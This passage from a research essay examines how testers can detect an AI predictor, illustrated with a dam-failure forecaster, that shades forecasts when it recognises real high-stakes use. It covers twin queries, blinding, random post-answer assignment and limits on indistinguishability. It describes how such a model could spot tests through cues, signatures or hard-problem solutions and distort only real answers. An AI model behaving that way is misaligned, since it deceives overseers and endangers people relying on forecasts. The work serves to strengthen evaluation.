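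The tester can learn more by asking in each arm for both the chance that the spillway will fail and the chance that it will hold. A predictor that consistently shades its forecast to prevent an evacuation should lower the chance of failure from 12% to 8% and raise the chance of holding from 88% to 92%. If both numbers fall, the sentence about stakes has more likely just disturbed the forecast. Asking for several related probabilities in one query may also reduce the noise, since GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about all 14 events at once.

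Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the tester should record the size of each shift as well as its direction. *BeliefScope* (2026), which separates models' responses to evidence from their responses to pressure, tested an instruction to resist pressure on a Gemma model. The instruction reduced the average shift of the model's probabilities in the direction of the pressure, but the shifts became larger when measured without regard to direction.

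The tester needs more than one control sentence, because irrelevant details differ greatly in their effects. Marioriyad and colleagues found that labels for the author's gender changed choices by no more than 6 points, while labels for the date changed them by up to 71. Suppose the tester writes 19 irrelevant sentences and the evacuation sentence moves the forecast more than any of them. If the evacuation sentence were no different in kind from the others, that would happen only one time in twenty. Testing more dams with a single control can't provide the same assurance, because any peculiarity of that sentence would affect the forecast for every dam.

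## Can probes be built from real queries?

A tester who writes a probe from scratch has to imitate every sign of real use. Starting from a query that somebody really sent avoids most of that work. It also allows a test in which one of the two arms is the real query. Even if the predictor recognises the other arm as a test, its answers can still reveal that it is sensitive to stakes.

### Rewriting invented queries

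The weakest method is to rewrite an invented query to look more natural. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven new versions of each of 371 role-playing scenarios. They scored the versions with a linear classifier from Nguyen and colleagues and kept the version of each scenario that scored as most like real use. The classifier then counted 26.4% of the prompts as real use, up from 14.8%, but still classed nearly three-quarters as tests.

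After the rewriting, the share of deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the models' awareness of being tested, but at least one of the rewrites also changed the request. In the original, the model had to play an employee who spreads false rumours about a colleague, while in the new version a user competing with that colleague asks for advice on spreading them. Even without considering whether it was being tested, a model might refuse to help a real person do something that it would act out in a role-play. Rewriting a dam query carries the same risk, because making the sentence about the stakes more natural may also change the stakes it describes.

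Heavier rewriting helps more, but models still find the real transcript more realistic in most comparisons. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the share of comparisons in which the model under test found a simulated transcript more realistic than a real one. Their cycle of criticism and revision raised this share from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8. For coding tasks, they also ran the model inside the software it would use after release. Combining the two methods raised the share for GPT-5.5 from 0.1% to 9%. A dam tester could similarly send probes through the district's own request form.

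The model under test also criticized the drafts and chose between them. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that this creates an opportunity for collusion, though they saw no sign of it. A goal-directed predictor in that role could approve drafts that kept the cue it relied on.

### Starting from the log

Tests are much more realistic when they begin with real material. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, an AI tester takes over partway through a real coding session. A judge preferred the resulting transcripts to other real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for sessions invented from scratch. The comparison used only ten original sessions. Invented details could still arouse suspicion. For example, Kimi K3 wrote that one made-up version code looked like a "fake mocked value".

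In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) keep even more of the original. They sample real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a new model write the next reply. Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll had proposed the idea in 2025. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the regenerated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. This comparison favoured the method, because GPT-5.2 had written both the real replies and the regenerated ones.

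Earlier messages written by a different model may carry its style. When Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine of the final messages, the original model's identity still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variance in how much the conversations looked like tests, with no steady decline as they regenerated more. When they kept only the user's first message and one reply, the model's identity explained 2.8% of the variance if that model had written the reply, and 1.0% if the judging model had written a new one.

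Most of the trace therefore seems to lie in what the earlier model wrote. A dam query is a single message with no earlier replies, so copying it from the log largely avoids the problem. The problem returns if an AI wrote the inspection summaries or if the context includes an older predictor's answers.

How a tester runs a logged query can matter more than the query's text. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to predict that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. After release, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation's software and the real service's. But the rate would also rise after release if a model had recognised the simulation and held back. Before treating such a gap as evidence that a model recognised the test, a tester should run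 the logged queries through the real service's software.

### Twin queries

Even with a realistic query, a tester can't detect a distorted forecast without a second answer to compare it with. Williams and colleagues look for misbehaviour that a grader can identify in a single reply, but a forecast of 10% looks the same whether or not it is honest.

A tester can build a probe, or twin query, by copying a real query and changing only what it says about how the answer will be used. The tester then compares the two answers, and nobody acts on the answer to the copy. A brief search found no published trial of this method, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The closest work it found was *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of a model's behaviour by editing prompts and measuring how often the behaviour changes.

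Suppose a dam is in worse repair than the one in the earlier examples. The honest posterior probability of failure is 30%, and the district will evacuate the town if the predictor's answer is 20% or more. A predictor that lowers its answer to prevent the evacuation responds to the district's query with 10%. The tester then sends a copy of the query with a note that the answer is for a training exercise. The table compares this pair with an ordinary stakes probe, in which both queries are tests.

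| Predictor | Ordinary probe: exercise | Ordinary probe: evacuation | Real query | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Distorts real answers and recognises tests | 30% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Expects twins and matches its answers | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

A predictor that recognises tests can hide its sensitivity to stakes in an ordinary probe by answering both arms honestly, since both are tests. In a twin pair, one arm is a real query, so the predictor can answer both honestly only by giving up the distortion. If it recognises the twin as a test and answers 30%, but still distorts its answer to the real query, the tester sees a gap of 20 points.

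The tester doesn't have to copy every query. If they choose one in five real evacuation queries at random, after the predictor has answered, the predictor can't tell from a query whether it will be copied. After ten distorted forecasts, the chance that at least one of their queries has been copied is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the tester compares the answers before the district receives the forecast, they can also hold back a suspicious number.

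Because the predictor is stateless, the tester can also resend the original word for word and average several answers to each version.

### When the twin looks too real

The predictor may not believe that the copy is for an exercise, because the file still contains this morning's seepage readings, a town of 4,000 people and a request from the emergency office. Under the earlier break-even rule, a predictor that loses nine times as much by getting caught as it gains from distorting its answer will distort it when it is more than 90% sure that a query is real. If the file makes it that sure the copy is real, it will answer 10% to both versions and the gap between its answers will disappear.

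Disguising a twin therefore harms the test, although an ordinary probe depends on disguise. The tester wants the predictor to recognise the copy, and can add a heading from the testing office or say that the copy is a check. Deleting the town from the file would also make the stakes seem lower, but it would change more than the stated use.

Any added words could also shift an honest predictor's forecast. In one example from *Would this change your answer?*, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed the rate at which a model misdescribed the function by at least 50 percentage points. So, as with steering, the tester should make the same additions to queries about dams with nobody living below them.

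### When the edit removes evidence

The district's reason for asking may be evidence about the dam, as in the earlier example where the honest answers were 6% and 29%. If the same proportions apply here, the evacuation sentence is part of why the honest answer is 30%, and an honest predictor that believes the exercise statement would give about 7% for the twin.

The tester would then see 30% and 7% from an honest predictor, and 10% and 7% from one that distorts only its answer to the real query. The dishonest predictor would look more consistent than the honest one. A coin toss can't solve this problem, because the use of a real query is already fixed.

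A better edit keeps the original reason for the question and removes only the answer's influence on the decision. The copy could say that the district asked in order to decide whether to evacuate, but that a separate survey will now settle the decision and this answer will be archived. If the mention of the survey carries no evidence about the spillway, the honest answer is 30% in both versions. However, the predictor may suspect that its answer to the copy could still affect the decision, since the copy still describes a possible evacuation.

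Twins are also unsuitable when the forecast can change the outcome, as it does when the district lowers the reservoir in response, because the tester can't choose a harmless use for a real query.

### When the predictor expects a twin

A predictor that expects twins can give the copy the same distorted answer. It can do this without remembering its first answer, by ignoring the stated use and answering 10% whenever a file like this one describes a dam above a town. It might learn to do so if its training data described the testing programme. The tester should also remove the real query and its answer from the copy's history, because otherwise the predictor could repeat the number.

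To match its answers to a real query and its twin, the predictor must also distort its answers to any genuine exercise or archive request that resembles a twin, which gives people more wrong forecasts to check. Twins can therefore push a predictor from distorting only its answers to real queries to distorting its answers to a whole class of queries. Comparing the two versions won't reveal this distortion, so the tester needs evidence from outside the pair.

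Outcomes are the most direct evidence. If spillways rated at 10% fail 30% of the time, about 25 independent forecasts with known outcomes give the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Few districts have that many dams in such poor condition, and one wet winter could damage several at once, so their outcomes wouldn't be independent. If a spillway is repaired, the tester can't observe whether it would have failed otherwise. Outcomes may also come too late to warn a town below a failing spillway.

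An independently trained predictor gives a second opinion immediately, even on questions whose outcomes nobody will learn. If it answers 30% where the first answers 10%, an engineer can examine the file before the district decides. But the disagreement doesn't show which predictor is wrong. Two honest predictors can differ because they have different priors or learned from different records. The weaker one may also miss something in the seepage readings that the stronger one used correctly.

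The tester can learn more by comparing the two predictors on many dams. If the first predictor's estimates are 20 points lower for dams above towns but match the second's for dams above empty valleys, a general difference in how they assess spillways can't explain the gap. But owners may maintain dams above towns more carefully, so the gap could also come from honest disagreement about how much that maintenance helps.

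Independent predictors are also hard to build. Two predictors built from the same language model could inherit the same bias against evacuations and both predict 10%. Training them on separate data would reduce the risk of shared faults, but each would have less data to learn from, and their honest forecasts would probably differ more.

### Getting enough real queries

Privacy restricts which real queries testers can use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details and excluded business accounts, requests sent directly from other software and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. A dam authority's queries would probably fall into one of these groups. Removing names can also create a new cue that a query is a test, such as a dam called "D". The district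 could avoid much of this by running twins on its own system, with the original files.

Outside researchers usually have to rely on public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead of recent private data, the average error in their predicted rates of misbehaviour rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and is unlikely to contain many evacuation decisions.

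A new predictor has no real traffic before release, but testers can replay queries sent to its predecessor. This seems to work reasonably well while people keep using the system in similar ways. With a perfect simulation of the real service, the largest error in OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The first predictor of its kind has no predecessor, but the district could send it copies of real requests for a season while engineers kept making decisions as before. The predictor might still learn from its training data that nobody would act on its answers during the trial.

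High-stakes queries are rare even after release. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest sampling risky cases more often and correcting for this in the estimates. A district could similarly make a twin of every evacuation query but only a few of the routine ones.

That still may not provide enough evidence. A 20-point distortion would stand out in a single pair. But if changes in wording add as much noise as steering did in the earlier example, the tester would again need about 25 pairs to detect a four-point distortion reliably. A district that considers three evacuations a year would take more than eight years to collect that many.

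## Can a predictor be kept from knowing how its answer will be used?

The district could make real use look more like a test, rather than making a test look more like real use as the methods so far do. It could leave out of every query how the answer will be used, or it could decide whether to use the answer only after the predictor has given it.

### Leaving the use out of every query

Under this kind of blinding, the district sends the predictor only an inspection file and a proposition about the spillway. The text is the same whether the request is for an exercise, an archive or an evacuation decision, so the predictor has no statement of the stakes to react to.

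Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, warned that AI systems that know they are being tested will probably try to pass, even if they lack the property under test. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they proposed three levels of secrecy for hiding a system's situation from it. The lightest is to filter sensitive material out of what the system reads. A stricter one lets the system interact only with a virtual environment that holds few clues about the outside world. The strictest puts all of the system's computation inside a virtual world and requires a proof that nothing in it reveals anything significant about the world outside, though Babcock et al. doubt that such a proof is feasible.

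A predictor that forecasts dam failures can't be confined to a virtual world, because it has to know about dams. A question about a dam above a town also implies high stakes, whatever else the query leaves out. The district could delete the town from the file, which would help a little. Suppose the predictor loses nine times as much by getting caught as it gains from preventing an evacuation, so it distorts its answer when the odds of real use exceed 9 to 1. If, with the town deleted, it puts the chance that anyone lives below the dam at 30%, its expected gain falls to 30% of what it was, and the break-even odds rise to 30 to 1.

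But the predictor may recognise the dam from its height, its river and the year it was built. Babcock and colleagues report a disagreement about how much a system can deduce from little information. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much about how the world works from very little data, while Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. The dam predictor has an easier task than either of them had in mind, because it learned about the world in training and only has to match a file to a place.

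Blinding also removes information that the predictor needs. In the earlier example, the planned evacuation was evidence that raised the honest answer from 12% to 29%, and a blinded predictor would miss it. The district can recover most of the difference by putting the engineers' worries in the file, since they are better evidence than the fact that somebody asked. This doesn't work when the forecast affects the outcome, because the predictor can't allow for the operator lowering the reservoir unless it knows that the operator will do so. The Scientist AI guardrail can't be blinded either, because it works by estimating how likely a harm is if the system releases a particular answer.

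### What blinding does to a stakes probe

If real queries never mention stakes, any query that does must be a test. Suppose the district sends 900 real queries for every 100 test queries, and every test query states a use, as does one real query in ten. The odds that a query that states a use is real are then 90 to 100, far below the 9 to 1 odds for queries overall. To bring them back to 9 to 1, the district would have to state the use in every real query, which means giving up blinding.

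The tester therefore has to choose between blinding the predictor and testing its sensitivity to stakes. Blinding prevents the predictor from selectively distorting its answers in response to stated stakes, which is the behaviour the probe was meant to reveal. This may suit a district that only wants good forecasts, but one that wants to know whether its predictor has goals learns nothing, and may find out at a bad moment. If an official one day forwards a query with the emergency office's emails still attached, the predictor can see what is at stake, and no earlier test will have shown how it responds.

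A tester can still check whether the predictor reacts to stakes that it infers. The tester leaves out how the answer will be used in both arms, and changes the number of people living below the dam from 4,000 in one arm to none in the other. Both arms then look like ordinary blinded queries. As before, better maintenance of dams above towns could explain part of any difference between the two answers, so the tester would need to know roughly how large that effect is.

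### Deciding after the answer

Post-answer assignment doesn't hide the use of an answer. It makes sure that there is nothing to hide yet:

1. The district sends the query with everything it knows, including the planned evacuation.
2. The predictor answers, and the district seals the answer so that nobody can read or change it.
3. A random draw decides, with probability p, that the district will use the answer. Otherwise the district withholds it from the decision and gives it to the tester to check.

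The same queries go into the draw whatever their eventual use, and the draw ignores their content, so every feature of a query is exactly as common among the answers that the district uses as among those it checks. A cue therefore multiplies the odds by

P(cue | used) / P(cue | checked) = 1,

and the predictor's credence that its answer will be used stays at p. Even the best judge in EvalDetectBench would score an AUROC of 0.5 on this task, because the fact it is trying to detect doesn't exist when it answers.

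The draw has to be independent of the answer as well as the query. If officials quietly repeat the draw whenever a forecast is alarming, the number the predictor chooses affects whether anyone uses the forecast. The draw must also be unpredictable. A capable predictor could work out the result in advance if a program computed it from the date, but not if it came from a public lottery held after the forecast was sealed.

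The draw lets the district set the credence r in the earlier decision rule, so the predictor distorts its answer when

pG > (1 − p)L,

where G is again the gain from distortion and L the expected loss if the tester checks the answer. Take the predictor from the earlier examples that loses 99 times as much by getting caught as it gains on an ordinary query. It stays honest as long as p is no more than 99%, so the district has to withhold only one forecast in a hundred. For the evacuation that matters twenty times as much to the predictor, the district has to withhold about one forecast in six. The table adds the case in which a check exposes only one distortion in eleven.

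| Smallest share of forecasts to withhold | Checks always expose a distortion | Checks expose one in eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query | 1% | 10% |
| Evacuation worth twenty times as much | 17% | 69% |

The district therefore has to withhold the most forecasts in the cases where it needs them most. It also has to guess G and L, which nobody can measure directly.

### Stakes statements that are true

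Ordinary stakes probes usually contain at least one false statement, and many of their problems arise when the predictor treats that statement as probably false. If a random draw determines whether the answer is used, the district can truthfully write "this answer will decide the evacuation with probability 80%". It can include such a sentence in every query, so its presence doesn't reveal which queries are tests.

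The district can also use this to test for sensitivity to stakes without faking either query. Since the predictor is stateless, the district can send it two copies of a real query. In one, the district states that the answer has a 95% chance of deciding the evacuation, and in the other, a 5% chance. The district then makes a single random draw with those probabilities to choose which answer to use, so both statements are true and it always gets a forecast.

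An honest predictor should return the same number for both copies. Both mention the evacuation, so any evidence that provides is the same, and the percentages are not evidence about the spillway. A predictor that lowers its estimate only when the estimate is likely to matter might return 8% for the copy with the high probability and 12% for the other. The tester still needs a harmless control sentence with the same percentages.

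As with the twin query, a predictor that expects the comparison can escape it by returning 8% for both copies.

### Where the idea comes from

The random draw goes back to the counterfactual oracle, a design that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out for an AI that can only answer questions. They deliberately assumed the worst, an arbitrarily intelligent system that seeks reward and has at least one possible answer that would trick people into releasing it. In their scheme, a rare random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. When no erasure happens, the oracle is shut down with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

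R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if an erasure happened and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best policy is to report what it expects F to be if the answer stays hidden.

One test of this used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Public predictions were partly self-fulfilling, so a company that would have made 6 without any prediction made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. When trained only on the erased rounds, the network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be without a public prediction. Its public predictions were still wrong by the amount that publishing them changed the profits.

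The district wants that error in a forecast about its dam. In the example where the operator lowers the reservoir in proportion to the forecast, a counterfactual oracle would forecast a 12% risk, the operator would act, and the risk would fall to 6%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

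*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram to explain why the oracle is safe. The diagram shows two parallel worlds, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle's reward depends only on the world in which nobody reads the answer, so it has no incentive to influence the actual one.

The counterfactual oracle and post-answer assignment use the same draw for different purposes. For an oracle that values only its assigned reward, any chance of erasure above zero is enough, because the answer that maximises the expected reward is the same at one in two and one in a thousand. Hiding the draw's result from the oracle matters for accuracy rather than safety, because an oracle that knew its answer would be read would earn zero whatever it said and have no reason to be right. The predictor in the dam example, however, may have picked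 up a preference for keeping the town in place from human text, and no designer can set the value of that preference to zero when people read the answer. The predictor therefore has to be kept from knowing much more than Armstrong and O'Rourke require, as the table above shows.

Their design is more useful while a predictor is still learning. The title of one forum post summarizes the idea: *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The training cases are a random sample of the real ones, so there is no consistent difference between training and use for the network to learn. A contributor to another forum discussion, *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, describes the scheme as separate "training" and "use" episodes. If the designers fixed that split before the system answered, and chose different sorts of question for each, the predictor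 would again have cues to tell them apart.

Bengio and colleagues say that the Scientist AI takes inspiration from a "counter-factual disconnection approach", which they credit to the 2017 guidelines of Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy. The guidelines, a precursor to blinding, describe disconnecting a system by isolating its hardware, limiting its outputs and withholding information from it. The counterfactual part, in which a system answers as if nobody will read the answer, is in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper.

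### Questions that never resolve

A random draw deters distortion only if the tester can score the answers that the draw sets aside. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict their oracle to questions whose answers an automated system can score. They write that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after the answer is erased.

The tester can replace outcomes with other checks, such as drilling or a second predictor, but for questions that are hard to check, the district ends up in the right-hand column of the table. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest another way around the problem for a different design, an oracle that picks from a short list of safe answers. To judge its choice of the most promising research project, they would fund that project and a random one, then reward the oracle for the difference in results. A district could have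 the predictor rank its dams by the chance of a hidden cavity, then drill at the top-ranked dam and at a random one. This checks the ranking without anyone knowing the true probabilities, but it wouldn't detect a predictor that raises or lowers all its estimates by the same proportion.

### Emergencies and exempt subjects

Withholding one evacuation forecast in six sounds indefensible when people live below the dam, so the district might exempt emergencies from the draw. The predictor could then be certain that its answer to any query it recognises as an emergency would be used. Exempting any other subject, whether for legal reasons, secrecy or caution, would likewise make that subject a cue again. The exempt subjects are likely to be the ones with the most at stake.

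The district could rely on its engineers when the draw withholds a forecast. That works for an evacuation, which doesn't affect the spillway, but less well for lowering the reservoir. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased, because the first may predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. If the engineers lower the reservoir on another system's advice, the tester can no longer learn what would have happened without a forecast.

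*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids losing forecasts by moving the erasures into the system's internal model. The system plans as though its answer might be erased, but the real answer always reaches the people who asked. This leaves no unread answers to score, so the method depends on the designers' control over how the system plans. Designers don't have that control over a trained predictor. The closest equivalent is to ask the predictor how likely failure would be if no answer were released, but its estimate may be wrong.

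The district could instead use every forecast and randomly choose which ones to investigate afterwards. If the checks are reliable, investigating slightly more than one grave forecast in five would deter the predictor in the example, because its expected loss would exceed its gain. If the checks catch only one distortion in eleven, even investigating every forecast would fail, because the predictor would gain 20G from the evacuation and expect to lose only 9G. Withholding can still work in that case because it also removes the gain. Random investigation doesn't blind the predictor, which knows that the district will use its answer. The district may also discover a distortion only after the spillway has failed.

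I think random investigation is the better choice for most emergencies, and the pair of true statements is even better when the district only wants to detect a simple reaction to stakes. Withholding makes the most sense for routine forecasts, where a missing answer does little harm.

### Belief in the draw

Armstrong and O'Rourke don't discuss whether their oracle believes in the erasures. A predictor with goals acts on its own estimate of p, and all it has is a sentence in a query and whatever its training data say about the district. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the draw is a sham and the district uses everything. Its credence that its answer will be used is then

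r = 0.2 + 0.8p.

The share of grave forecasts that the district must withhold rises from 17% to 21% with reliable checks, and from 69% to 86% with poor ones. With poor checks, even withholding every grave forecast will not keep the predictor honest if its suspicion exceeds 31%.

A predictor's suspicion may also vary with the subject. If it has read about how officials behave, it could reasonably expect them to break the seal when a town is in danger, even if they follow the draw in every other case. The district has to follow the draw in hard cases and be known for doing so. It could publish each draw and what it did with the answer, so that later training data contain a long record. The Scientist AI's training data could record the output of the program that made the draw as a fact, but the district's account of what it did next only as a claim.

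### Is deception needed?

Instead, the district could tell the predictor that nobody ever acts on its answers. If the predictor believed this, r would be close to zero and distorting its answers would never be worthwhile. But models often doubt such statements, and news of a real evacuation based on the predictor's forecast could reach the next round of training data.

Lying also reduces the trust that the district needs for the draw. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to weigh sources by their reliability, so it would give little weight to a true statement about use from a district with a record of false ones. Blinding and post-answer assignment avoid this problem because blinding only withholds information and the statement about the draw is accurate.

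The Scientist AI is meant to make secrecy unnecessary as well. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They want to train the predictor "within the box", so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. A predictor without preferences could know that its forecast will decide an evacuation and still return 12%. The predictor can therefore be told how its forecasts will be used, as long as it isn't rewarded for the results. Those results can enter a later training run, but only as ordinary data.

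Consequence invariance also forbids the district from choosing between versions of a predictor by their errors after deployment. The district can still use the answers it checks to decide whether to trust the predictor. Selecting on unread forecasts alone would break the rule as written, but it would avoid most of the danger that the rule addresses, because an unread forecast can't have improved its own score by changing the world.

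## Can probes ever be made fully indistinguishable from real use?

A tester who writes probes in advance can make them very similar to real queries, but some real queries will contain things the tester couldn't have written. The tester can avoid this problem by waiting until the predictor has answered and then choosing at random which answers to use, but this only works once the predictor is in service. Even if the probes are indistinguishable from real queries, a tester may need thousands of queries to find a rare distortion.

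### An exact definition

For every possible query x, let P(x | probe) be the chance that a probe reads exactly like x, and P(x | real) the chance that a real query does. The total variation distance between probes and real queries is

T = ½ × Σ |P(x | probe) − P(x | real)|,

where the sum runs over all possible queries. T is 0 if every query is equally likely to come from either source, and 1 if no query could come from both. Probes are fully indistinguishable from real use when T = 0.

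The best possible detector picks the more likely source for each query. If probes and real queries are equally common, it is right with probability (1 + T)/2. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to telling human writing from AI writing, notes that no detector can do better than a coin toss when T is 0. If 90% of the district's real queries and 60% of the probes carry a job number, and nothing else differs, T is 0.3. A detector that answers "real" whenever it sees a job number, and "probe" otherwise, correctly classifies 90% of the real queries and 40% of the probes, for an average of 65%.

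A small T also limits how many answers the predictor can distort without risking detection. The share of real queries with any given feature can exceed the share of probes with it by at most T, so a predictor that never distorts its answer to a probe can distort at most a share T of its real answers. In the earlier example, a cue appears in 1% of real queries and in no probes. If nothing else differs, T is 0.01, and a predictor that distorts its answer whenever it sees the cue reaches the limit.

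### What a detector's score implies

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC rather than T, but a high AUROC sets a minimum for T. At any threshold, a detector wrongly flags some share f of the real queries. It can then correctly flag at most a share f + T of the probes, and never more than all of them. Averaging this limit over every f from 0 to 1 gives the highest possible AUROC:

A ≤ ½ + T − T²/2.

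*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that some pairs of distributions reach this limit. Subtracting both sides from 1 and doubling them gives

(1 − T)² ≤ 2(1 − A).

The best judge that Li and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.89, so (1 − T)² is at most 0.22 and T is at least 0.53. An ideal detector would classify those transcripts correctly at least 77% of the time if both kinds were equally common.

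This result holds only for the transcripts Li and colleagues tested. They took their real transcripts from public sources and say the mixture is unlikely to match any one provider's traffic. A dam authority that builds probes from its own records could have a much smaller T, or a larger one if it writes the probes carelessly.

A low AUROC doesn't prove that T is small, because the detector may be poor. Even if a hundred detectors fail, the predictor may still detect a difference that they missed. The tester can be sure that T is 0 only by designing the test to guarantee it, for example by taking queries from a single pool and assigning them to the two groups at random.

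If the predictor has limited computing power, the tester only needs probes that no feasible computation can distinguish from real queries. Cryptographers call this weaker standard computational indistinguishability. Probes could meet it even if T is close to 1, because T also includes differences that would take far too long to find.

### Many queries together

A predictor that sees many queries at once can use small differences to tell probes from real use. Suppose 55% of real queries give rainfall in millimetres and only 45% of probes do, so T is 0.1. With a single query, the best detector is right only 55% of the time. But a batch of 1,000 real queries will contain about 550 with millimetres, and a batch of 1,000 probes about 450. The standard deviation of each count is about 16, so a predictor that sees the whole batch will rarely confuse the two.

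For the general case, define the overlap between the two distributions as

B = Σ √(P(x | probe) × P(x | real)),

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. B is always at least 1 − T, and B² is at most 1 − T². For n independent queries from the same source, the probabilities multiply, so the overlap becomes Bⁿ. Writing Tₙ for the distance between whole batches,

1 − Tₙ ≤ Bⁿ ≤ (1 − T²)^(n/2) ≤ exp(−nT²/2).

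Tₙ is therefore at least 1 − exp(−nT²/2). With T = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the bound is over 0.99. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) reaches a slightly weaker bound by counting how many samples have a given feature, as in the rainfall example.

A stateless predictor can't combine queries in this way, so it is still right only 55% of the time on the thousandth query. A tester can therefore use an imperfect disguise with such a predictor.

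A long context would undo this benefit. If each query comes with 200 earlier ones, all invented by the tester with T = 0.1 for each item, the distance rises to at least 0.63 and the best detector is right at least 82% of the time. One long query can have the same effect. For example, an inspection file with hundreds of invented gauge readings gives the predictor hundreds of small clues.

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) derives an upper limit of 1 − (1 − T)ⁿ on Tₙ. To guarantee that a history of 1,000 invented queries has a distance below 0.1, the tester needs T below about 0.0001 for each query. Copying a genuine history into the probe is much easier, because material drawn from real use in the same way as a real query's history adds nothing to the distance.

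### What a tester can't fabricate

Some evidence of real use is hard to imitate because it comes from events that happen after the probe is written. Suppose a flood hits the district in August, after the tester has finished a set of probes. Real queries in September will describe the flood. The tester could have invented a flood, and the predictor couldn't look it up, but it would take a lot of work to convincingly imitate the rain gauge readings, river levels and damage reports from a real one, which agree with each other in great detail. A tester who writes new probes in September can use the real records.

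Digital signatures could also let a predictor distinguish real requests from probes. The district can sign each request with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. A predictor that had learned the public key and could do the arithmetic could treat every signed query as real. The district could sign the tester's probes too, but an outside auditor would need the district's cooperation, and the district's own staff could no longer use a signature to confirm that a request was genuine.

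A predictor could also wait for the solution to a particular hard problem, such as the factors of a number published years ago that nobody has been able to factor. It could check the answer with a single multiplication, and no tester could write the query until somebody had factored the number. The predictor would have to wait for that specific number, because a tester could otherwise multiply two large primes and put both the product and the factors in a query.

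Srivastava proves a general result of this kind. In his construction, the model's users hold a secret that lets them put a valid solution in every real query, while a tester who guesses at random almost never finds one. No efficient tester who can only send queries and read answers can then tell a safe model from an unsafe one appreciably better than by guessing. The proof assumes that the tester can't compute the underlying function forwards, because a tester who could would be able to choose a solution first and then work out the problem it solves. This worst case is unlikely for a dam predictor, because real requests about a spillway don't include the factors of a famous number. A predictor that distorted its answers only when it received them would probably never do so.

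Unprecedented situations are a more ordinary obstacle. If a landslide blocks the river above dam D for the first time on record, the tester has no earlier case to copy. The tester could have imagined a landslide, but its details would differ from those of the real one, and nobody can calculate T for a kind of query that hasn't yet occurred.

The mix of real queries also changes after release. Suppose the probes match real use perfectly on the first day, but a year later 5% of real queries include readings from a new type of sensor. T is then at least 0.05.

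Srivastava calculates how badly such a mismatch can mislead a tester. Suppose one kind of query makes up one in a thousand probes but one in five real queries, and an unsafe predictor would distort its answers to all of them. After 100 random probes, the tester will probably have seen no such query, and so can't tell whether the share of distorted answers in real use is zero or 20%. Any method of estimating that share will, in the worst case, be wrong by at least 4.5 percentage points on average.

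Post-answer assignment avoids all these obstacles because the used and checked answers come from the same live queries. T between the two groups is exactly 0 for a history of any length.

| Feature of real use | Probe written before release | Twin of a live query | Random draw after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later events | Missing or invented | Copied | No difference |
| Signed request | Missing, unless the district helps | The edit breaks the signature | No difference |
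| Solution to a published problem | Missing | Copied | No difference |
| Situation with no precedent | Missing or invented | Copied | No difference, but perhaps only one draw |
| Change in the mix of queries | Out of date | Copied | No difference |

The draw can't help a tester who has to approve the predictor before release, because there are no live queries yet. It also helps little in a one-off crisis. If a landslide produces only one query and the answer to it is drawn for use, the tester has no unused answer about a landslide to check.

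### Why a perfect disguise isn't enough

If T is 0 and the predictor distorts its answers to a share e of real queries, it will distort the same share of probes. The chance that none of n probes is distorted is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/e. For a distortion that affects one query in a thousand, Srivastava calculates that the tester needs 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of encountering it, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

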